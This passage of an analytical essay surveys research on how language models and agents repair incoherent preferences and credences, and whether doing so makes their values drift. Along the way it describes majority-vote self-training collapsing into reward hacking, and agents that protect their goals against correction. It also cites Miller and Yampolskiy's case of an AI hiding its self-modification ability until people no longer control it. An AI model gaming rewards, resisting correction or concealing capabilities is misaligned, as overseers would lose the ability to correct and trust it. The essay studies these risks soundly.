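Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to avoid this problem by adding a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims as true or false without any help from people. It then trains the model on those labels. The method scores each possible labelling by

αP − I

where I counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. P measures how well the labels predict one another. To calculate it, the method hides each label in turn, takes the probability the model gives that label after seeing all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The constant α determines how much P counts relative to contradictions.

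If P were the only requirement, the method could label every claim "true", since each label would then be easy to predict from the rest. Counting contradictions rules this out when the claims include opposite comparisons. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
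4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

There are 16 ways to label these claims true or false. Requiring exactly one true claim in each opposite pair leaves four and rules out labelling every claim true. Two of the four don't fit a single idea of harmlessness, because honesty and cheating are harmless in one, and lying and correct code are harmless in the other. The remaining two are exact opposites, with honesty and correct code harmless in the first and lying and cheating harmless in the second. The logical constraints allow both, but the model assigns the first a higher probability because of what it learned about harmlessness during its original training.

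The method needs the logical constraints more on some tasks than on others. On Alpaca, where it judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, it almost always gave every claim the same label when the constraints were removed. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, this rarely happened, and removing the constraints reduced accuracy only moderately.

Finding the best labelling is impractical for more than about a thousand claims, so ICM uses an approximate search. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one label at a time, fixing any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes accepts changes that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues also tried starting from the model's initial answers to every claim, but the search often got stuck on a poor labelling. ICM therefore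 isn't designed to stay close to those answers.

The table shows accuracy after training on ICM's labels and after training on reference labels. The reference labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and crowdsourced human judgements for Alpaca. The last column gives the best result from CCS probes.

| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
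| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

Before this training, the models were often no better than chance on these tasks, so many of their answers must have changed, mostly for the better. But ICM seemed to preserve something of the original model. Models given randomly altered labels that were equally accurate overall did substantially worse than models given ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of each task.

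ICM fails when the right labels depend on something the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used ICM to judge which of two poems that person would consider better. It did no better than chance. The model had no information about this preference, so the experiment doesn't show a model losing a preference it already had. But if an agent used the same score to repair its own preferences, the unusual ones would be at a disadvantage, because they are hard to predict from the rest.

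*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when methods like ICM work. It defines coherence as the joint probability of the model's behaviours, measured by the model as it was before any further training. Its main theorem is that self-improvement succeeds if that original model approximates the process that produces the correct answers well. On this account, coherence helps because it draws on what the model has already learned, so pursuing it with a poor model could reinforce its mistakes.

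### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues train a model by rewarding agreement among its answers. The model answers each maths problem 32 times. Every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. If the model answers 12 fourteen times, 15 ten times and 20 eight times, training makes 12 more likely, even if the correct answer is 15. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

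The method can still improve accuracy, because the most common of many answers is correct more often than a single answer. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on others. On two of the sets, it improved about as much as a model trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy on the test problems peaked at roughly double its level before training.

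The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final level achieved by training with correct answers, and then collapsed. Accuracy collapsed similarly on one of the other sets after the model had gone through it more than twice.

As accuracy collapsed, the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that this strategy maximizes the reward, since identical answers always agree. The collapsed model resembles an agent that has made an arbitrary repair, but its answers may still be incoherent, because the reward only compares answers to the same problem. A model that answers 5 to both "2 + 2" and "3 + 3" earns the full reward, even though the two answers are inconsistent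 with each other.

Models may keep some abilities when training on majority votes collapses. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after such a collapse, models gave a wrong but consistent final answer, while their reasoning stayed largely structured. They also scored similarly on coding and general knowledge tests as they had before it.

Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies. Setting aside 1% of the problems, with their correct answers, was enough to show when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems also prevented collapse, even after three passes through them. They also collected the original model's most common answers before training and used them as fixed targets throughout. This made training much more stable and gave accuracy similar to the method's own results.

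The fixed targets are the most relevant to repair. When the targets come from the model as it changes, each shift in its answers also shifts the standard for judging later answers. With fixed targets, the model can't earn more reward by giving every problem the same answer. It will still learn any mistakes in the original majority answers, but those answers also limit how far it can move from its original beliefs.

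Collapse also did not occur when the training set was very small. On a set of 30 competition problems, the model settled on an answer to nearly every problem and repeated it on each attempt, so the reward produced no further change and accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large training set keeps supplying new problems, which keep pushing the model towards giving the same answer to all of them.

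Later tests suggest that stable training is the exception. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tried two such rewards, one for agreeing with the majority and one for the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, every model became unstable except one specialised in mathematics. That model stayed stable on maths problems when rewarded for agreeing with the majority, but it collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), the conditions under which training without correct answers works are still unsettled.

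### More coherent preferences in larger models

The best-known evidence on preferences compares different models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the results. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation between choices.

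The utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled groups of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The largest models' preferences did so less than 1% of the time. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three options are cycles.

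A rate below 1% could still leave many cycles. With 500 outcomes there are about 20.7 million groups of three, so a rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 cycles. Any two outcomes appear together in only 498 of these groups, so reversing one preference breaks at most 498 cycles. At that rate, the model would have to reverse at least 416 of its 124,750 preferences, or about 0.3%, to become coherent.

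The way Mazeika and colleagues combined the answers can also hide inconsistency. A model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between the two options in every pair, even though its answers depended on their order. The ladder tests in *Incoherent Values?* give further reason for doubt.

If the trend with size is real, it is some evidence against arbitrary coherence. Models that each became coherent by adopting an arbitrary ranking would tend to have very different preferences. But Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because models learn from overlapping data. The shared preferences may still not be the ones the developers wanted. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny having such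 preferences when asked directly.

They therefore also tried to rewrite a model's utilities to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, using citizen profiles drawn from US census data. They report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new situations. The aim was to change what the model preferred, so keeping its original preferences would have counted as failure. If the method works as they describe, developers can change which outcomes a model prefers even when its preferences are already coherent.

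Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to futures that reversed a strong preference. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

None of these experiments shows what happens to a model's preferences when researchers train it only to be consistent. To find out, they could record its choices between many pairs of outcomes, train it to remove cycles without telling it which preferences to keep, and ask the same questions again. They could then compare the number of reversed preferences with the smallest number needed and with the number a random ranking would reverse. A result near the minimum would suggest that training finds something near the closest repair, while a result near the random figure would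 mean that training made the model coherent but erased most of what it had preferred.

### Behaviour that outlasts a restored setting

An agent built on a language model can also change even if the model doesn't. It may read a written self-description before every task and carry memories from one task to the next. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested what happens when someone edits the self-description, lets the agent build up memories, and then restores the original description.

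The original description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty. The edited version told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. While the edited version was in place, users repeatedly told the agent that they valued speed and confidence, and the agent decided whether to remember this. It then gave advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to install an urgent security patch with incomplete information. A second model scored the advice from 1 to 7.

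| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the agent's score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of them (68%) remained after Tallam restored the original description. The edit also lowered its score for thoroughness, and about 94% of that loss remained.

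Tallam calls the experiment preliminary because it used one family of models and five tasks. It also had no condition in which the agent built up memories under its original description. Without one, we can't tell how much of the lasting change came from the edited description and how much from the users' requests for speed, which an agent might reasonably remember. The 68% figure is also uncertain because the edited agent had already reached the top of the scale, so the original change may have been larger than measured.

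The experiment shows how an agent can be consistent in more than one way, although it involved no training for consistency. The agent's behaviour matched its self-description before the edit and while it was in place, but not after Tallam restored the original description. Clearing the memories would presumably have removed the conflict and brought back the original behaviour. Editing the self-description again to match the memories would also have removed the conflict, but would have made the change permanent.

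## Arguments about agents that rewrite their own preferences

An agent that can edit its own preferences can choose for itself how to become coherent. Since coherence is so much cheaper to reach than fidelity, one might argue that such an agent's values will drift:

1. A capable agent starts with incoherent preferences or credences.
2. Its incoherence costs it resources.
3. Any coherent attitudes would stop the loss.
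4. The coherent attitudes closest to its own are costly to find.
5. So the agent adopts coherent attitudes that are cheap to find.
6. So its values drift.

Step 5 assumes that the agent will repair its attitudes, though it might accept the loss or avoid it another way. Step 6 assumes that easy repairs ignore the original attitudes. The first four steps are also open to doubt.

### Whether incoherence costs enough to matter

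Step 1 is easy to accept for credences, because an agent with many of them generally can't check them all against one another. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent estimating the probability of a mathematical claim. The agent may give a higher probability that the claim and a certain lemma are both true, because the lemma suggests a proof. These answers conflict, but the agent never compared them. For preferences, the evidence is mixed, since people and large language models both seem to have some cycles but not many.

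Arbital supports step 2 with the example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a city it prefers. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller takes three rides and ends up back there, $150 poorer. Neither the traveller nor its programmers would need a theory of rationality to see that this wastes money. If people can predict a harmful mistake, a more capable agent should be able to find it too. Arbital concludes that strong and general optimisation should remove any incoherence that is visibly damaging and easy to fix.

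Incoherence can waste money even when preferences contain no cycle. In one version of the Allais paradox, an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If nothing has a value of 0 and $1 million has a value of 1, the first preference implies that $5 million is worth less than 10/9, and the second implies that it is worth more.

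Arbital describes a way to exploit this with two ten-sided dice that give a number from 00 to 99. One gamble pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and the other pays $5 million on 91 to 99. The agent pays a cent to hold the second gamble. If the first die then shows a 9, the first gamble is certain to pay $1 million, so the agent pays another cent to switch back. The agent could remove the conflict by becoming bolder when $1 million is certain, or more cautious when a win is unlikely. Either change stops the loss, but they alter its attitude to risk in opposite directions.

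A cost doesn't guarantee a repair. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives four conditions under which an agent would reform itself without outside help:

- it can detect the incoherence;
- the realistic chance of loss is large enough to deserve attention;
- the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent;
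- it can alter its own preferences.

The traveller would probably notice three taxi fares, but a cycle that runs through a hundred options might never show up in a day's trades. The second condition fails if repair costs more than it saves. If the traveller expects to go round three more times, it expects to lose $450, so a repair that takes $1,000 of computing isn't worth making. Grace has pointed out that the agent regarded every trade in the cycle as an improvement, which is why the third condition can fail.

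Designers might block the fourth condition by preventing an agent from editing itself. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro doubts that this would work. He imagines a system that feels revulsion at changing its own code. It might build other agents to do the modified computations, or add a new layer on top of its code and make the changes there. But a system would do either only if it already had a strong motive to change, so the second and third conditions still matter.

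AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter. An agent may also have better uses for its effort. Becoming coherent takes self-knowledge, and an agent with limited computing power that works on this has less left for learning about the world, which is mostly what it needs to earn money or build a bridge. People who spend years working out what they want don't obviously achieve more than other people.

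One reply is that long tasks demand coherence, because a builder who keeps changing its mind about where a bridge should go will never finish it. But the task only requires the builder's actions on the bridge to fit together, so a builder with circular preferences about sugar can still finish it.

### Avoiding the loss without a repair

No theorem proves in general that an agent must either maximise expected utility or lose resources. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects its four axioms to expected utility, but it doesn't cover losses. Money-pump arguments connect violating the axioms to losing resources, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent will trade.

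Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, is the easiest to give up. Suppose an agent can't compare a job in Oslo with one in Lima, and still couldn't if either salary were $100 higher. It might swap the Oslo job for the Lima job, then swap the Lima job for the Oslo job at $100 less, ending up with something worse than it started with. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It could adopt a policy of refusing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the Oslo job at full pay, it would then refuse the same job at lower pay and keep the Lima job.

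If the agent's preferences have gaps but no cycles, and it can foresee the trades on offer, it can follow this policy without changing any preference or acting against one. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't directly apply to an agent with gaps.

A cyclic agent can use a similar policy, but it has to act against some of its preferences. Suppose the traveller refuses any taxi to a city it likes less than one it has already left. It pays $50 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco. It then refuses the ride to San Jose because it likes San Jose less than Berkeley, even though it still prefers San Jose to San Francisco.

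The policy has drawbacks. The traveller has to remember where it has been, and a trader who could erase its memory could exploit it again. Where it ends up also depends on where it began. It would settle in San Jose if it started in San Francisco, but in Berkeley if it started in San Jose. An agent that wanted to predict its own behaviour, or let others predict it, might therefore still prefer a single ranking, though it doesn't need one just to stop the loss.

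### What competition rewards

Step 3, the claim that any coherent attitudes would stop the loss, is true of money pumps. A money pump fails against any agent with a complete ranking, so this kind of competition does not protect an agent's original preferences.

Competition still favours some rankings in other ways. An agent that ranked every option at random might prefer less money to more. Nobody could money-pump it, but it would give its money away. If the traveller wants to stop losing money, it has a reason to reject any such ranking, but no reason to favour one city over another.

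Agents that keep and use their resources well will also tend to outlast those that don't. AI Impacts compares an incoherent agent to a company that alternates between three chief executives with different plans, and wastes effort as each undoes the work of the last. If the company settles on one executive, it will get more done, whichever plan it follows. But it will survive longer with a plan that makes money than with one that spends all its money on sculpture. So competition may cause value drift in a particular direction, towards valuing resources, even if agents' original preferences gave resources little weight.

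### The gap between cheap and arbitrary

Step 4, that the closest repair takes a lot of computation to find, relies on hardness results about the worst case. Even if the worst case is common, step 5 doesn't follow for preferences, because some fast methods respect the original attitudes. Greedy repair, which accepts each preference unless it would close a cycle, takes at most about 17 minutes for a thousand options at a billion steps per second. An arbitrary ranking takes about a millionth of a second, but an agent that cared at all about its present preferences would have little reason to ignore them all for a one-time saving of at most about 17 minutes.

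AI Impacts expects agents that reform their own preferences to remain much like their former selves. It gives the example of an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. A trader could sell it a red ball for 15 and buy it back for 10, gaining 5 blue balls each time. AI Impacts suggests that the agent is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin.

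The example favours preservation because prices have a middle, unlike the traveller's three cities. The traveller could become indifferent between the cities, but this would give up all three of its preferences, and any strict ranking has to reverse at least one. Greedy repair would keep two of the three, though which two depends on the order in which it processes them.

Some small fixes don't produce coherence. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, is indifferent between coffee and cocoa, prefers cocoa to milk, and prefers milk to tea. It notices the cycle and decides to value cocoa and milk equally. It is now indifferent between coffee, cocoa and milk, but it still prefers tea to coffee and milk to tea, so the cycle remains. An agent that makes only small local changes could keep making them for some time without becoming coherent.

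An agent could also put off the choice. If it expects money or computing power to be useful under every ranking it might adopt, it can gather these first and search for a good repair later. The delay would help preserve its original preferences if it eventually searched. But the longer it pursued resources, the more it would behave like an agent that valued them for their own sake.

Computational hardness is a more serious obstacle for credences. No known fast repair method always leaves coherent credences unchanged, and repairing credences in small groups can miss conflicts. An agent that insisted on full coherence might well have to accept credences that have little to do with its evidence.

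### Why an agent would protect its goals

A capable agent might refuse to adopt new values because they would interfere with its present ones. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. For example, an agent that wants to win at chess can expect to win fewer games if it loses that desire, so the desire gives it a reason to resist the change.

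*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this argument works. In its example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agent by how each evaluates the change. Suppose the agent now wins 60% of its games and would win 1% if it stopped caring about the result.

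| Agent | How it evaluates a change | Score without the change | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will play as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing how it will play | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant agent is indifferent and might make it by accident, and the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions by that function in the situations it reaches. The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, for example to compute its moves faster.

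Everitt and colleagues strengthened an earlier result from *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard showed that a policy of never self-modifying can be optimal, whereas they showed that all the optimal policies of a realistic agent are essentially harmless. Hibbard's agent chooses both an action and a policy for its next step, always picking the pair with the highest value by its present utility function. If another policy did strictly better from the next step on, it would have to pick a better pair at that step than the agent's own policy would. But the agent's own policy always picks the best pair available, so there is no such policy. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or alter its program, and that it changes policy only for a strict improvement.

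Both proofs assume that the agent already has a utility function, so that some policy has the highest value. An agent with cyclic preferences has neither a utility function nor a highest-value policy. Suppose the traveller considers the three smallest repairs to its preferences, each a ranking that reverses one of them. One ranking puts San Francisco first, one San Jose and one Berkeley, and the traveller expects to live in whichever city comes first. By its present preferences, it prefers the San Francisco repair to the Berkeley repair, the San Jose repair to the San Francisco repair, and the Berkeley repair to the San Jose repair. These preferences form the same cycle as its preferences between the cities, so it can't use them to choose a repair.

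Omohundro says that self-improving systems will first clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and that this leads almost all of them to protect those functions. The proofs by Hibbard and by Everitt and colleagues concern only the protection. Most of the risk of drift from repair arises earlier, when the agent chooses which utility function to adopt. Protection could then make that choice permanent. If the traveller settled on San Jose arbitrarily, it would then have a reason to resist reconsidering. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist correction.

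Goal preservation still limits the repairs that an incoherent agent would accept. If the traveller prefers all three cities to a desert, and no chain of preferences leads from the desert back to a city, it will reject any ranking that would send it to the desert. The argument protects preferences outside the cycle, but it can't determine how to repair the ones inside. For the agent with five options, the single stray preference for E over A puts them all on one cycle, so the argument protects none of its preferences.

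Even a coherent agent may fail to preserve its goals if it makes small mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that gains between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and multiplies the value of each later step by a further discount factor γ. It may choose actions whose value is up to ε below the best. They show that after t steps of possible self-modification, the future value it loses can be as much as the smaller of

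ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

up to a constant factor. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, this bound begins at 0.01 and grows by about 11% per step. At step 67 it reaches 10, which is all the value the agent could ever gain from then on. This can happen because a loss of 10 that lies 66 steps ahead counts today for less than 0.01. The agent may therefore accept a modification that will ruin its later performance, and each decision still looks almost perfect when it makes it.

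Errors in what the agent knows do less damage. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step but it optimises perfectly, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, and this loss doesn't grow over time. Mistaken beliefs about the environment also cause only a fixed loss, because the agent keeps choosing the best action given its almost correct knowledge.

These are worst-case results, like the hardness results for repair. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, and they don't predict that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast. But any real agent will optimise imperfectly, so its values could drift even if it started with a perfectly faithful repair.

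### A present self that repairs later ones

Some conflicts are between an agent's preferences at different times. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) discusses an agent that divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until the reward arrives. On Tuesday the agent will have a choice between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday.

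| When the agent compares them | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 |
| Tuesday, unmodified | 16 | 15 |
| Tuesday, after Monday's repair | 8 | 10 |

On Monday the agent wants to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it will take the 16. A trader could charge it a small fee on Monday to swap a claim to the 16 for a claim to the 30, and another on Tuesday to swap back. But its preferences on any one day are coherent, so unlike the traveller, it has a single standard for choosing a repair.

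On Monday, the agent can bind its later selves by changing the divisor to 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the agent divides the 16 by 2 and the 30 by 3, just as it did on Monday. This repair is exact and, by Monday's standard, perfectly faithful, and it requires the agent only to keep count of the days.

By Tuesday's standard it isn't. If the agent first gained the ability to edit itself on Tuesday, it would take the 16 and then impose Tuesday's preferences on all later days. The result therefore depends on which self first gets to make the change. The repaired agent also becomes steadily more patient. An unmodified agent always values a reward today twice as much as the same reward tomorrow, but a hundred days after the repair, the repaired agent values it only about 1% more. The Monday self wanted this for that day, but an unmodified agent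 would not behave this way when the day came.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI system might leave the conflict in place. Its creators may have prevented it from editing its utility function, or it may dislike changing itself. It might find it easier to restrict its later self, for instance by reducing that self's resources or access to information. It might hide its ability to change until people no longer controlled it. Or it might be racing to capture resources that were moving out of reach as the universe expanded, and think that it would lose too many of them if it paused even briefly to make the repair. The last two reasons would only postpone the repair, but the others could prevent it.

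Miller and Yampolskiy also describe a case in which a coherent agent would want different values. Suppose another agent can credibly threaten it with great harm unless it hands over resources. If the threatened agent could visibly give itself an intrinsic dislike of yielding to blackmail, the other would have no reason to make the threat. The threatened agent's original values would favour the change, so this wouldn't be value drift in the narrow sense.

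### Simpler values in place of the old ones

Agents may also become coherent by replacing many values with a few general ones. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* is named for this process, in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo compares it to scientific progress, as when physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare.

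A scientific theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. For values, Ngo says, the balance is between simplicity and preserving the values and goals the agent already has, which he calls conservatism. One way to make this exact is to have the agent choose the ranking that minimises

C + λR

where C is the length of the ranking's description in bits, R is the number of its preferences that the ranking reverses, and λ is the weight it gives to conservatism. If λ is very large, the agent chooses a closest ranking, and if λ is zero, it chooses the simplest ranking whatever it wanted before.

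Suppose an agent has compared every pair of 1,000 options, which makes 499,500 preferences. A closest ranking reverses 5,000 of them but follows no simple rule, so listing it takes about 8,530 bits. A rule such as "prefer whatever brings in more money" takes perhaps 100 bits but reverses 50,000. The agent will adopt the rule if it weights each reversal at less than about 0.19 bits. It would then reverse 45,000 more preferences than it needed to.

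For this reason, systematization can cause drift even when a close repair is easy to find. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only as a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He worries that an AI system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value power over the world. But systematization can also have good results, as when a system that values obedience and human morality comes to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting.

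Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people. Human brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial neural networks, so people need simple values more. Training also changes a network gradually, and developers may deliberately build in conservatism because a system whose core values often shifted would be unreliable. Even a system only as conservative as people would hesitate to adopt a goal that its current values condemn. Ngo therefore doubts that AI systems would simplify their values all the way to a goal like filling the universe with one kind of molecule.

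Other features of training favour simplicity. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps a system generalise. A system rewarded for describing its intentions before acting might also come to favour intentions it can explain quickly. Nobody has measured how these pressures balance, and Ngo accepts that the whole account is very speculative.

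Simplification can also make values narrower. Ngo calls this value concretization. For example, a system that values acquiring resources may come to value only money if it then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource. Simplification may also lead a system to drop a value that doesn't fit the rest. If all its other values have merged into one general value, the value that doesn't fit accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so dropping it would simplify the system's values considerably.

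A reader objected that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to rewrite itself to value W instead, even if W is a simple summary of all three. The agent could use W as a shortcut for quick planning and check now and then that W still served X, Y and Z. On this view, people who come to value the shortcut for its own sake are making a mistake that an ideal agent would avoid.

Ngo replied that the old values often give no definite answer. Someone who believes in both honesty and kindness may have no procedure for cases where they conflict, and may not be sure what counts as a lie. Keeping both values unchanged would leave these questions open. He compared such values to the idea that animals are well fitted to their surroundings, which was confused before Darwin and changed when his theory clarified it.

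The reply is convincing where the old values gave no answer. The traveller's preferences, for example, can't determine where it should live, so a general principle that did might override little. The reply is less convincing for the person who becomes a utilitarian and starts lying, because many of those lies were clearly wrong by the person's old values. An agent could adopt a general principle for the unclear cases and keep its old answers elsewhere, but the result would take longer to describe.

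### When only the beliefs change

An agent can act very differently after a repair even if its preferences between outcomes stay the same. Suppose an automated inspector decides whether to close a bridge. Closing it has a utility of -10. Leaving it open has a utility of -1,000 if the bridge is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The inspector has credence 0.03 that the bridge is unsafe and 0.95 that it is safe. These credences should add up to 1 but add up to 0.98, so the inspector is slightly incoherent.

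| Repair | Credence that the bridge is unsafe | Expected cost of leaving it open | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest by squared distance | 0.04 | 40 | Close |
| Certain that it is safe | 0 | 0 | Leave open |
| Certain that it is unsafe | 1 | 1,000 | Close |

Becoming certain that the bridge is safe changes the inspector's credences by only 0.03 and 0.05, much less than the other repair that uses only 0 and 1. But it reverses the inspector's original decision, which even the original credence of 0.03 would have supported, because at that credence the expected cost of leaving the bridge open was 30.

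The inspector would also lose its reason to learn more. With a credence of 0.04, it expects to lose 10 by closing the bridge straight away. With a perfect test, it would have to close the bridge only 4% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.4, so it would pay up to 9.6 for the test. Once its credence was 0, it would pay nothing. A bad result wouldn't change its mind if it learned in the standard way, which never raises a credence of 0.

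An observer could mistake this for a change of values. With credence 0.04, leaving the bridge open would make sense only if the loss from a collapse were less than 250, so an observer who assumed the inspector had that credence would infer that it cared less than a quarter as much about collapses as it really does. The inspector's values haven't drifted in the narrow sense, but the people on the bridge are in as much danger as if they had.

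Competition is more likely to expose mistaken beliefs than altered preferences. A trader can't exploit the traveller for having settled on San Jose. The inspector's new credences are also coherent, so nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against them. But the inspector would now stake any sum on the bridge being safe, and anyone with a more accurate estimate could expect to profit. An agent that adopts arbitrary credences will therefore tend to lose bets and make serious mistakes, which gives it some reason to look for better ones. Adopting an arbitrary ranking of cities may never lead to losses that prompt the agent to reconsider.
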